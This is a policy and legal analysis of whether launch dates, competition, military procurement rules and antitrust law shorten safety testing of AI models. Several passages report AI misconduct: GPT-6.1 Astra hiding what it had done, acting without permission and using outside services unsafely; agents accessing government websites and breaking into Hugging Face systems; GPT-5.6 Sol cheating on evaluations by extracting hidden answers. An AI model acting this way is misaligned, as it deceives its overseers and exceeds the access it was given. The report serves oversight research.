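A testing window of fixed length can also become less adequate as models improve, and two weeks is already less adequate than it was in 2025. In METR's tests, o3 could finish about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half. Evaluators now want to see how models handle much longer projects. If a single run takes three days, a tester with 10 days can complete only three runs, unless it can do several at once.

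### Two releases that OpenAI held back

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model, which it had already postponed once, by about three weeks for more testing because it couldn't recall the weights after release. This is the clearest example here of an AI developer missing a public release date in order to test.

OpenAI said it needed more time for testing but didn't say how many days it had originally planned. It delayed the release despite competition from Chinese companies, which were releasing strong open-weight models at the time. OpenAI never published an estimate of its losses from the delay, which probably caused some embarrassment and gave developers a few weeks to settle on a rival's model.

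In the other case, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026, a day before its developer conference, that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Reports differed on how final the decision was. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story in Newsday, described a delay. *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called it a cancellation but thought a later launch was still possible.

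Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment, meaning how well it does what people want. It was also more deceptive, such as by hiding what it had or hadn't done during a task. It pushed ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Jain said the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

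GPT-6.1 Astra apparently had no public release date. Gangwar, citing the Journal, wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch it sometime in October and could have announced it at the conference. That plan was internal, so OpenAI had no promise to break. A firm in this position loses almost nothing by missing its date, so the earlier model of testing time predicts that it will delay the launch if more testing is worthwhile. Astra fits that prediction, but we can't tell from this case what OpenAI would have done if Altman had promised the model on stage a month earlier.

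Delaying then was also fairly cheap for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier the same month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Customers could keep paying for those models, so OpenAI lost only the extra revenue that a better version would have brought in. It also had plenty of other things to announce, as it was advertising more than 20 launches for the conference (Reece, 2026, *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*). Reece did expect the delay to disappoint customers who were already tempted by the price and quality of Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI hasn't said how much the delay cost.

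The political situation may have made caution more attractive. OpenAI had recently disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation, and it had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Releasing a model known to ignore its users' limits would have looked very bad that week. Reece also suspected that OpenAI had arranged the Journal interview to lower expectations for the conference. The test results may still have been the real reason, but a company under less scrutiny might have responded to them with a filter and a warning in the system card.

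Astra's problems were also the kind a developer can find quickly, because OpenAI could run the same tests on Astra and its recent predecessor and see that Astra did worse. A short evaluation period is long enough for that comparison, but it is much less suited to finding a danger that no earlier model had.

### Other reasons for short testing

OpenAI attributes its shorter safety testing to automation. Computers can run thousands of test questions overnight, and AI models can now help check the results. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used automated monitoring to read the model's reasoning. The monitoring caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Reading all of that reasoning by hand would have taken much longer.

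But some of the time saved is spent working out whether the results mean anything. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested with the same software. In some cases the model extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answers. METR's estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it counted the cheating attempts. Even with faster automated tests, someone has to decide what counts as cheating and how to score it.

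Smaller changes between models could also justify shorter tests. Suppose a developer used to release one model a year after 26 weeks of testing, and now releases 12 a year with two weeks of testing each. Testing time per model has fallen by 92%, but the developer still does 24 weeks of testing a year. If each model differs only slightly from the last, most of the earlier results still apply, and two weeks may be enough to check the changes.

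How well it works to test only the latest change depends on the change. GPT-5.2 scored almost five percentage points higher than GPT-5.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software development test, which suggests a modest change. But on OpenAI's GDPval test of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5 four months earlier. Several modest changes had added up to a large one, which a company can miss if it tests only the latest change. GPT-6.1 Astra's version number suggested a small change, but the model behaved worse than the one it was meant to replace.

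Frequent releases also limit how long testers can spend on each model. If a new model arrives every four weeks and the same team tests them in turn, the team can't spend more than four weeks on any model without falling behind. Delaying one launch by a week wouldn't fix this, because the limit comes from the pace of releases rather than any single launch date.

Cost limits how much testers can do in the time they have. Larger tests use more computing power, and good test material has become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find serious software flaws that nobody had published. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million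 to $2 million, not counting the cost of running it. If a small evaluator can't afford this, another month from the developer won't improve its testing.

The access testers get can also matter more than the time they have. OpenAI agreed to a four-month pilot with Apollo Research to examine whether its models might act against users and whether its safeguards would detect this. The pilot is far longer than any recent pre-release test in the table above. But Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed it, and the limits might prevent a definite answer, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September.

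Some evaluators may get no access at all. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let Britain's AI Security Institute test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Without access, the institute has no time to test a model, however long the developer waits before launch.

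Outside evaluators are in a weak position to object to any of this because developers mostly give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side". He thinks short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests all result from this dependence. If he is right, a developer with no deadline might still give outsiders only a few days, because nobody can require it to allow more.

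This dependence also affects the evidence. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR signed off on the final text. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in that longer study, although METR could share its main conclusions freely. An evaluator that relies on this cooperation may play down a complaint about time, while an unnamed tester talking to a journalist has no such reason to hold back and might exaggerate. METR's mild remark about o3 and the "reckless" quotation in the Financial Times could therefore describe the same schedule.

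Developers may also have moved some tests earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that this is too late to catch incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. A longer final evaluation window wouldn't have prevented that. If developers follow Apollo's advice, the final window could shrink while total testing increases, so a report of "only five days" of final testing would be less alarming than it sounds.

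### Announcements, rivals or neither?

| Model | What the public knew beforehand | What happened to the date | Safety testing time | Best-supported reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | An event three days away | It held | One week | An internal launch date |
| o3 | Test scores, then "a couple of weeks" | It slipped, then held | Days to three weeks | Rivals, according to unnamed sources |
| GPT-5.2 | A leaked plan to launch the next week | It held, and may have moved forward | Unknown | Disputed |
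| Open-weight model | A launch the following week | It slipped by about three weeks | Extended by an unknown amount | OpenAI couldn't undo the release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Apparently no date | OpenAI dropped its October plan | Unknown | Poor test results |

None of these cases shows that a capability claim shortened safety testing. OpenAI made its boldest claim about o3, then took almost four months to release it. The evidence that public launch dates shorten testing is slightly stronger. OpenAI launched both o3 and GPT-5.2 when Altman had promised it would, and either promise could have stopped testers from asking for another week. But OpenAI also missed a public date for its open-weight model, so a public date doesn't always prevent a delay.

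The evidence that internal launch dates have shortened safety testing is stronger than the evidence for public ones, though most of it concerns GPT-4o. An internal date can put as much pressure on testers as a public one if their managers treat it as fixed. But it is easier to abandon, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, because no customers or journalists are expecting a release that day.

Competition probably shortens testing more than announcements do, mostly by speeding up releases in general. The Financial Times' sources blamed competition for the short tests in 2025, and it is hard to believe OpenAI would have released GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1 if it had no competitors. But the effect of competition is difficult to separate from the other explanations. For example, smaller changes between models are a technical reason for shorter tests, but a company may choose smaller changes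 because it fears going three months without a launch.

We can't say how much each cause contributed to the fall in testing time from six months to a few days. At least some of the fall reflects automation and a different way of counting, and the part that affects outside evaluators may be due more to their weak bargaining position than to launch dates. We can also learn little from the two delays about the hardest case, a paid flagship model with a public date and customers waiting for it, because one product was free and the other had no public date.

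Developers could provide much better evidence with almost no extra work. In each system card, they could list the release date they were aiming for when testing began, the dates on which internal and outside testers received each version, and the date they released the model. If testing was regularly shorter when a model was late but its launch date hadn't changed, it would be fairly obvious that the launch date was the cause.

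## Do customer contracts set deadlines for AI testing?

Contract dates are harder to study than launch dates because most contracts between AI developers and their customers are confidential. Outsiders rarely know whether these contracts contain dates. The clearest public example of a customer asking for AI models on a schedule is the US military, whose deadline applies mainly to its own testers.

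### The Pentagon's 30-day criterion

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), issued a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with AI vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. He also made this a primary criterion for buying models in future.

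The criterion affects which vendors win future contracts, but it isn't a delivery date in a signed contract. A vendor whose models take 45 days to arrive doesn't owe damages under the memorandum, but it may lose the next contract to a vendor whose models take 25 days.

The 30 days start when the public gets the model. By then the developer has finished its pre-release safety testing, so the deadline limits the time for the work the military and the vendor do afterwards. A former defence official describes this work as "arduous" in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Staff have to find computing power, track users' security conditions and compile the data the model will use. One defence agency builds the secure environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get into it or the model could get out.

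If a developer postpones its public launch by three weeks to fix a safety problem, the Pentagon's deadline also moves by three weeks. The criterion therefore gives the developer no direct reason to shorten its own testing. A developer whose military version is running late could even delay its public launch to gain time, though few would make all their other customers wait for the sake of one.

The pressure on the developer is indirect. If the military needs 56 days to prepare a model, then to finish within 30 days of the public release it must either cut 26 days of work or start 26 days before the release. If it starts early, the developer has to support the military's testers while its own staff finish their safety tests, and any late change to the model could make the military's results out of date. Frequent releases make this worse, because with a new model every four weeks, the military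 would have to start on the next one before the 30 days for the last one were up.

### Testing as a "blocker"

Hegseth also called for a "wartime approach to blockers". He wanted to eliminate blockers to data sharing, permission to operate software on military networks, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The last item suggests that Hegseth saw testing requirements themselves as part of the problem, though a blocker to testing could also be something that stops testers from doing their job, such as a shortage of staff.

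He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, including tests required only by department policy. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's briefing for defence contractors, predicts that the new approach will shorten the time for testing and authorisation. It also suggests that companies may need separate product strategies for the military and for other customers. That could leave a developer with two versions of a product to test.

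Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, so he may have meant the behaviour of AI models or agreement among officials. He ordered monthly reports on how quickly the department's leading AI projects put systems into use. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said these measures would become benchmarks for programmes across the department. The memorandum also requires measures of how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help, but not of how thoroughly the systems have been tested for safety.

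Some people were worried about the department's attitude to testing before the memorandum. After the department signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 2025, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, criticised officials for mentioning "risk management practices" but not test and evaluation. He told DefenseScoop that they should have said they would work closely with the companies on testing. However, an official's choice of words is weak evidence of what the department's testers were doing.

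### What NSPM-11 adds

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, is a broader order to the military and intelligence agencies. It gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could acquire the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. The aim is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Unlike Hegseth, Trump didn't set a maximum number of days per model.

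Trump also required "rigorous" security and functionality measures, including testing, and told officials to submit standard testing methods to the White House by the same October deadline. So NSPM-11 calls for both speed and testing, but it has no instructions for an agency that receives a model before its testers are ready.

A separate requirement could matter more for safety than the purchasing deadline. Agencies must use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The military doesn't want a supplier to switch off its software during a war. But if a developer needs approval before withdrawing a flawed model or adding a filter, the repair may take longer, which makes testing before deployment more valuable.

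NSPM-11 also tells agencies to terminate contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Repeated safety delays seem unlikely to count, because those policies require testing, though a company might worry because one of them is to make frontier models available "without delay". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the threat of termination as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

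The department's dispute with Anthropic was of that kind. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The department refused, designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reports that a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the department's actions were "illegal and baseless".

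### Has the military met its own deadline?

The public evidence comes from GenAI.mil, the military's main website for AI tools, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini.

| Product | Starting point | General availability on GenAI.mil | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Commercial release, February 2026 | April 2026 | About 8 weeks |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's announcement, 9 February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 29 weeks |
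| Grok | Agreement with xAI, around December 2025 | 31 August 2026 | About 8 months |

Only the Gemini row shows what Hegseth asked for, the time from public release to military use. Karen Dahut, Google's head of public-sector business, was proud that the military got the model "only eight weeks" after commercial customers, but that was almost twice the 30-day limit. Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) notes that military users had already had access to a preview for several weeks. If the preview counts as deployment, Google may have met the deadline.

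ChatGPT took much longer because it was new to the platform. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan in February, before the military version was ready. In June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that the company expected to launch in early July. The launch came about eight weeks late, after months of security testing, but neither OpenAI nor the department said publicly whether the tests caused the delay. At launch, the product ran GPT-5.4 Terra, although OpenAI already had GPT-5.6 Terra.

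So far the 30-day criterion looks more like a goal than a deadline that forces anyone to stop testing. OpenAI missed a date it had given for one of the largest customers in the world, and the military still launched the product. These cases may be weak evidence about routine updates, though, because the secure environment now exists. The time it takes to replace GPT-5.4 Terra with its successor would be better evidence of how the criterion works.

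### Microsoft's early test in India

A partner that already has a model can give the public access to it before the developer has approved it. In 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was meant to review releases of powerful new models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times in 2024 that, without the board's approval, Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that contained an early GPT-4.

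A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. The company later confirmed that some small tests had included an early version of the model, and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

These tests took place months before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so some members of the public in India were using an early version before its six months of testing were over. There is no public evidence that a contract date was the reason. Microsoft may just have wanted to see how well the model worked in a search engine. The case does show that a rule requiring approval isn't enough if nobody checks that the partner follows it.

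### Ordinary business customers

Most businesses buy access to models that a developer already offers. Software contracts often include a clause in which the customer agrees that its purchase doesn't depend on future features. Under such a clause, a bank that hoped for a new model in March has no legal claim if the model arrives in June, although it can switch to a competitor. A standard contract with this clause would put almost no legal pressure on the developer to shorten testing.

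Large customers can negotiate their own terms, but outsiders don't see those contracts. Some, such as Shopify, had GPT-5.2 for weeks before its launch. We don't know whether developers also promised any of them a release date, or what a developer would owe them for missing it.

You can't tell from a contract's size whether it sets a delivery date for a new model. For example, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand when it filed its prospectus. These promises to pay suppliers give Anthropic a strong reason to keep selling new models, but they don't require it to release a particular model by a set date.

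Anthropic's prospectus is one of the few documents in which a large AI developer has had to describe its commercial risks in detail. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that risk factors fill 93 of the document's 335 pages. One risk is that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Another is that safety work could slow the company down and reduce its revenue. As reported, neither warning mentions a customer deadline.

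A prospectus is also an uncertain guide to what a company will do. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. About a month later, Anthropic slowed down alone by delaying its next model's training.

### A contract that leaves time for testing

A customer that needs a new model by a certain date can still write the contract so that the developer gains little by cutting tests. The simplest way is to attach the penalty to the day testers receive the model, instead of the day the customer does. Here is an invented clause, using the dates from the earlier example of a late model:

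> The developer will give the release version to the agreed evaluator by day 30, and will pay the customer $100,000 for each day it is late. It will deliver the model when the agreed tests are complete and it has fixed and retested any problem above the agreed risk limit. It owes nothing for time spent on testing, fixing or retesting. Until delivery, the customer may keep using the current model at the current price. If the new model has not arrived by day 150, the customer may cancel without charge.

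Suppose training runs 20 days late, so testers get the model on day 50. Testing takes 30 days, and fixing a problem and retesting takes 10 more, so the customer gets the model on day 90. An ordinary contract promising delivery on day 60, with the same daily penalty, would instead give the developer an incentive to shorten testing.

| What the developer does | Delivery | Penalty in the ordinary contract | Penalty under the clause |
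|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the tests and repairs | Day 90 | $3 million | $2 million |
| Stops testing after 10 days | Day 60 | $0 | $2 million |

Under the ordinary contract, the developer saves $3 million by cutting the tests short. Under the clause, it pays $2 million for its late training whatever the testers do, and it isn't allowed to deliver on day 60. The customer still gets compensation when the developer is slow for ordinary reasons and has a working model while waiting.

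The clause doesn't remove all the pressure. The developer still wants to start charging for the new model, and it might hand over an unfinished version on day 30 to avoid the penalty. The contract would have to say that a major change restarts the clock unless the change fixes a problem found in testing. The evaluator would need to decide which changes qualify, because otherwise the developer could call any delay a safety delay. The contract also shouldn't include a discount like Southwest's, which would lower the price of the new model if tests led to tighter safeguards.

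Some customers will refuse terms like these, or ask for a discount, because they have their own launches to plan. Keeping the old model available makes this less of a problem, and it is fairly cheap if the developer is still running that model for other customers. It doesn't help customers who are buying the new model for something the old one can't do.

The Pentagon could adapt the same idea and keep its 30-day target. It could count the 30 days from when its own testers receive the release version, and allow an extension when they find a serious problem. The Barrier Removal Board can waive a test to save time, but the memorandum doesn't create a procedure for giving testers more time.

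## When does announcing a product early break antitrust law?

According to the Justice Department's 1995 memorandum on vaporware, a firm that announces a product early breaks US antitrust law only if it knows the announcement is false and the announcement helps it gain, keep or use market power. Neither condition depends on how thoroughly the firm tests the product before release. In one case, though, the plaintiff used a short testing schedule as evidence that Microsoft didn't believe its own release date.

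### Knowing that the announcement is false

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, covers what a firm does on its own. Having a monopoly is legal, so a plaintiff has to prove both that the firm has monopoly power and that it gained or kept it through "exclusionary" conduct rather than a better product, good business sense or luck. A firm can also break the law by attempting to monopolise a market, but only if it specifically intended to and had a dangerous probability of succeeding.

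The government's case against IBM, which began in 1969, could have settled how this applies to early announcements. According to Levy, one of the central accusations was that IBM gained market power by announcing computers that were still early in development. But the government dropped the case in 1982, before there was a judgment.

Courts set the rule in private lawsuits instead. In *ILC Peripherals v. IBM* (1978), the equipment maker Memorex challenged IBM's early announcement of a product called NCP. The judge found "nothing knowingly false" about the announcement and ruled for IBM on that point. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), MCI objected that AT&T had announced a new set of prices too early. The appeals court concluded from earlier cases that such an announcement must be "knowingly false or misleading" to count as exclusionary. It found nothing false in AT&T's press release or its application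 to regulators.

Failing to release an announced product doesn't prove that the company lied either. In a 1953 case that the Justice Department cites, the court declined to hold a company liable even though it never released the product it had announced.

Judge Stanley Sporkin, who had asked for the memorandum, also wanted to know whether a true announcement becomes illegal if the firm's hidden purpose is to defeat a competitor. The department's lawyers found little support in the case law for the idea that it does. A firm that improves its product or cuts its prices also hopes to take sales from its rivals, and antitrust law is supposed to encourage such competition.

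### Affecting the market

Even a deliberate lie is legal under section 2 if it makes no real difference to competition. In *Berkey Photo v. Kodak* (1979), the appeals court wrote that a competitor suing over misrepresentation would at least have to overcome a presumption that the effect on competition was trivial. Much of the case concerned Kodak's secrecy about a new camera and film, and the court held that Kodak had no duty to tell its rivals about them in advance. A dominant firm can therefore announce its plans honestly or say nothing.

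In 1995 the department's lawyers knew of no case in which a court had found that a false preannouncement had the required effect on the market. Stucke's review of vaporware cases in *How Do (and Should) Competition Authorities Treat a Dominant Firm's Deception* (2010) described no such case either. He found that few plaintiffs had brought vaporware claims and that even fewer claims had survived summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a case without a trial.

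Stucke thinks courts are wrong to presume that a monopolist's lie about a competitor has only a trivial effect when a small firm sues under the Sherman Act. Under the Lanham Act, which lets companies sue over false advertising, courts increasingly presume that the same lie caused harm if it was deliberate.

Regulators have had more success, but through settlements, which don't require a court to decide whether the announcements affected the market. In 1975 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) objected that Xerox had responded to competitors' new machines by announcing new copiers, and taking orders for them, before they were available.

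The more relevant settlement for AI is Intel's. In 2009 the FTC accused the chipmaker of misrepresenting industry benchmarks to make its processors look better than its competitors', among other things. In 2010 Intel agreed to a proposed order that would prohibit it from deceiving people about its benchmarks and product road maps. AI developers also compete on benchmark scores and hints about upcoming products, although Intel was much more dominant in its market than any one of them is.

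### Microsoft's 1995 settlement

The memorandum came out of an antitrust case about Microsoft's licences that did not formally involve vaporware. In July 1994 the Justice Department accused Microsoft of using unfair licence terms to protect its monopoly in PC operating systems, and filed a proposed settlement the same day. Judge Stanley Sporkin had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest. By then competitors were also publicly accusing Microsoft of vaporware, and Sporkin wanted to know why the settlement didn't address it.

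Microsoft's lawyer told Sporkin the accusation was false. A lawyer representing anonymous companies in the industry then gave Sporkin two internal Microsoft documents. In one, an employee listed "QB3 preannounce to hold off Turbo buyers" among his achievements, referring to a line of programming tools from Borland, a competitor. In the other, an employee described using an early announcement to reduce Borland's advantage from being first.

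Microsoft accepted that the documents were genuine but said they described legitimate competition. Its lawyer counted a product as "vaporware" only if it didn't exist at all when the company announced it, and didn't think a missed date mattered. The documents show that Microsoft timed announcements to hurt a rival, but they don't show that the announcements were false, which the department's test required.

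In *Memorandum Opinion*, Sporkin refused the settlement on 14 February 1995, partly because he thought it covered too few products and would do little to undo Microsoft's existing advantage. He also objected to vaporware, which he called "deceitful on its face". He accused the department of adopting a criminal standard, and pointed out that the government can also bring civil cases to stop a harmful practice without proving that anyone is guilty of a crime. He was especially unhappy that the department had threatened to withdraw from the settlement if he made it conditional on Microsoft giving up vaporware, even if Microsoft agreed.

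The appeals court reversed his decision later that year. It held that he had exceeded his powers in reviewing a settlement, and sent the case to a different judge with instructions to approve the settlement. Because the reversal was about the judge's powers, it gives little guidance on when preannouncements are illegal. According to Stucke, Congress disagreed with the court's narrow view of those powers and amended the law in 2004.

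### Caldera and the three-month beta test

The best test of the rule involved DR DOS, Digital Research's alternative to Microsoft's MS-DOS. In April 1990, Digital Research announced that version 5.0 would be available in eight weeks. Microsoft immediately began what one of its managers called an "aggressive leak" campaign about its own MS-DOS 5.0. The manager flew to several countries and told dozens of computer makers to expect the product by September, but it didn't come out until June 1991. The software company Caldera bought DR DOS in 1996, along with the right to sue.

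Microsoft (1999) asked the court to dismiss Caldera's claims before trial, saying they had "no basis in law or fact." In *Caldera, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp.*, Judge Dee Benson refused to dismiss the claim about preannouncements (Benson, 1999). He accepted that announcing an unreasonable release date probably isn't enough to break the law, especially if the plaintiff has no other complaint. But an unreasonable date can be evidence that the company lied. If a manager promised a product for the following week when nobody had written its specifications, a jury could infer that he knew the promise was false.

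Caldera's evidence included minutes of a meeting about Windows 3.0 that mention "fake" ship dates and "Lying to people on the team about schedules". Windows 3.0 was a different product from MS-DOS 5.0, and the lies were to Microsoft's own staff, but a public date based on a fake internal one is unlikely to be reliable. Another report, on MS-DOS 5.0 itself, is less damning. As Caldera quotes it, some staff had given best-case estimates and were surprised to find them on the official schedule, which sounds more like confusion than fraud.

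Caldera also argued that the September date left only three months for beta testing, when outside users try an unfinished version and report problems, and software makers adapt their programs to work with it. Caldera's expert considered the schedule unattainable. By Caldera's account, DR DOS 5.0 had needed five months of beta testing, even though Digital Research added no significant features after the first beta. Beta testing of MS-DOS 5.0 took almost 12 months, from Microsoft's first beta on 11 June 1990 to the product's release on 6 June 1991.

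That delay doesn't prove that anyone lied in the spring of 1990, but Microsoft could have checked its plan against the normal length of beta testing before giving computer makers a date. Testing time is useful evidence because outsiders can add up the remaining work and check whether it fits before the date, even when they can't tell what a manager believed.

Caldera wanted to turn this into a general rule. Software normally goes from a written specification to a prototype, working code, an early "alpha" version, a beta and then the finished product. Caldera argued that it is misleading to claim a product is nearly ready before it reaches an advanced beta, because testers may still find problems that force the company to change or remove features. The company could still describe what it was working on, as long as it didn't suggest that release was close. AI developers could apply a similar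 rule by not naming a release date until testers have the release candidate and early results.

However, a short testing schedule could mean either that the firm doesn't expect to meet the date or that it plans to test less than usual. Caldera's argument relied on the first explanation, so a jury would accept it only if jurors thought Microsoft would have insisted on a longer test. A firm known for releasing products after hardly any testing would have a better defence, because its dates would be more believable.

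In a second opinion that November, *Caldera, Inc. v Microsoft Corp*, Benson (1999) ruled that Caldera could present the preannouncements, licence terms and other conduct as parts of a single scheme, though Caldera had accepted that perhaps no part was illegal by itself. Microsoft then settled before a jury could decide the case, for an estimated $275 million, according to Stucke. Because the settlement covered the whole case, we don't know how much of the money was for the preannouncements. It also left open whether a plaintiff with a broader case like Caldera's has to prove that the defendant knowingly lied.

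### Should a careless date be enough?

The legal scholar Robert Prentice proposed a wider rule in a 1996 law review article, also called *Vaporware*. As Stucke summarises it, a monopolist should be liable if it didn't believe its announcement, had no reasonable basis for believing it, or knew of specific facts that contradicted it. The main change is the second condition, which would cover a manager who sincerely expects a product in September but hasn't asked the engineers.

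A leading antitrust treatise supports a similar standard, which would protect a monopolist's announcement if the firm's expectation is "both actually held in good faith and objectively reasonable". The Justice Department quoted this passage with approval, although its own test requires only that the firm not lie knowingly. Caldera also pointed to a 1985 FTC settlement in which Commodore, a computer maker, agreed not to say that a product would be available unless it had a reasonable basis. That was a consumer-protection case, so the FTC didn't need to show that Commodore had a monopoly.

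One argument for wider liability is that a monopolist suffers little for breaking its promises. Prentice noted that missed dates hadn't stopped Microsoft from dominating operating systems. Stucke adds that a monopolist needs to deceive people only occasionally, when a dangerous new competitor appears, and may prefer a damaged reputation to real competition. An honest but careless announcement can harm that competitor as much as a lie.

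The main reply is that early information helps buyers. A computer maker about to sign a three-year licence for one operating system would want to know that a better one was due in six months. Carl Shapiro, then a Justice Department official, pointed out in 1996 that announcements also help other companies make their products compatible. Release dates are also hard to predict, and almost half of the major software products in the count from 1985 to 1995 were more than three months late. If courts judged such dates with hindsight, careful firms might stop giving them.

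If firms withheld release dates, buyers would have less information, but safety testers might gain because there would be no announced date to meet. Requiring firms to have a reasonable basis for the dates they announce could also lead them to choose later ones, which would leave more time for testing. But the requirement would only address whether a date was realistic, and a firm could make an early date realistic by planning to skip tests.

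### An AI developer that skips tests to meet its date

Suppose an AI developer announces that its next model will be available on day 60. Its usual safety tests take 30 days. The table shows four possible scenarios.

| What the developer expects when it announces | What it does | Was the announcement knowingly false? | Days of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ends on day 50, then full tests | Releases on day 80 | Yes | 30 |
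| Training ends on day 50, then short tests | Releases on day 60 | No | 10 |
| Training ends on day 30, then full tests | Training runs 20 days late; releases on day 80 | No | 30 |
| Training ends on day 30, then full tests | Training runs 20 days late; releases on day 60 | No | 10 |

The developer in the second row can deliver on time only by skipping tests, and it has planned to skip them. Its announcement is true, so it has no problem under section 2. Only the developer in the first row lied, and it tests its model for the full 30 days.

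Even that developer would probably win in court. Sporkin put Microsoft's share of its market at well above 70%, and everyone involved agreed that the market was very hard for competitors to enter. By contrast, several large companies sell leading AI models, and many of their customers can switch easily. Early announcements may still persuade some buyers to wait or discourage a rival from entering, as some of the economic models predict, but a plaintiff would have to prove a much larger effect.

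A more specific promise could change the result. The treatise treats a misleading statement about a product's future quality in the same way as one about its date. If a dominant developer promised a "fully tested" model for day 60 while planning to skip most of the tests, the statement would be knowingly false even if the model arrived on time. The plaintiff would then have to show that customers chose the model, or waited for it, because they believed in the testing. A developer could avoid this risk by not mentioning tests. (Investors may have separate claims over exaggerated statements, under securities law.)

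Antitrust law may give a dominant developer a small reason to rush. Releasing on day 60 is strong evidence that the announcement was honest, while releasing on day 80 gives competitors something to sue over. In the earlier model of testing time, a firm with 14 days for testing keeps its promise if missing the date would cost it more than $11.5 million. A 5% chance of a settlement as large as Caldera's would add $13.75 million to the expected cost of missing the date, enough by itself to make the firm keep it. But so few of these claims have succeeded that 5% is almost certainly too high. At 1%, the added cost is $2.75 million, which would change the decision only for a firm that was already close to keeping its date.

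A developer that needs more time can reduce this risk by correcting the date as soon as it knows, preferably once and by a realistic amount. Caldera accused Microsoft of moving its date back in small steps to keep customers waiting, and a developer that announced five one-week delays might appear to be doing the same. Dated records of what its testers found would help it show that each delay was genuine.

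### Can rivals agree to wait?

If competition shortens testing, the obvious solution is for competitors to agree to slow down together. Such an agreement would have to comply with section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts have long interpreted this to mean agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. They treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects, and weigh the benefits and harms of others.

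Section 1 doesn't apply to a developer that decides on its own to wait. But two leading developers would risk violating it if they agreed that neither would release a new model before 1 June. They would be agreeing not to compete on speed, and customers would get both models later.

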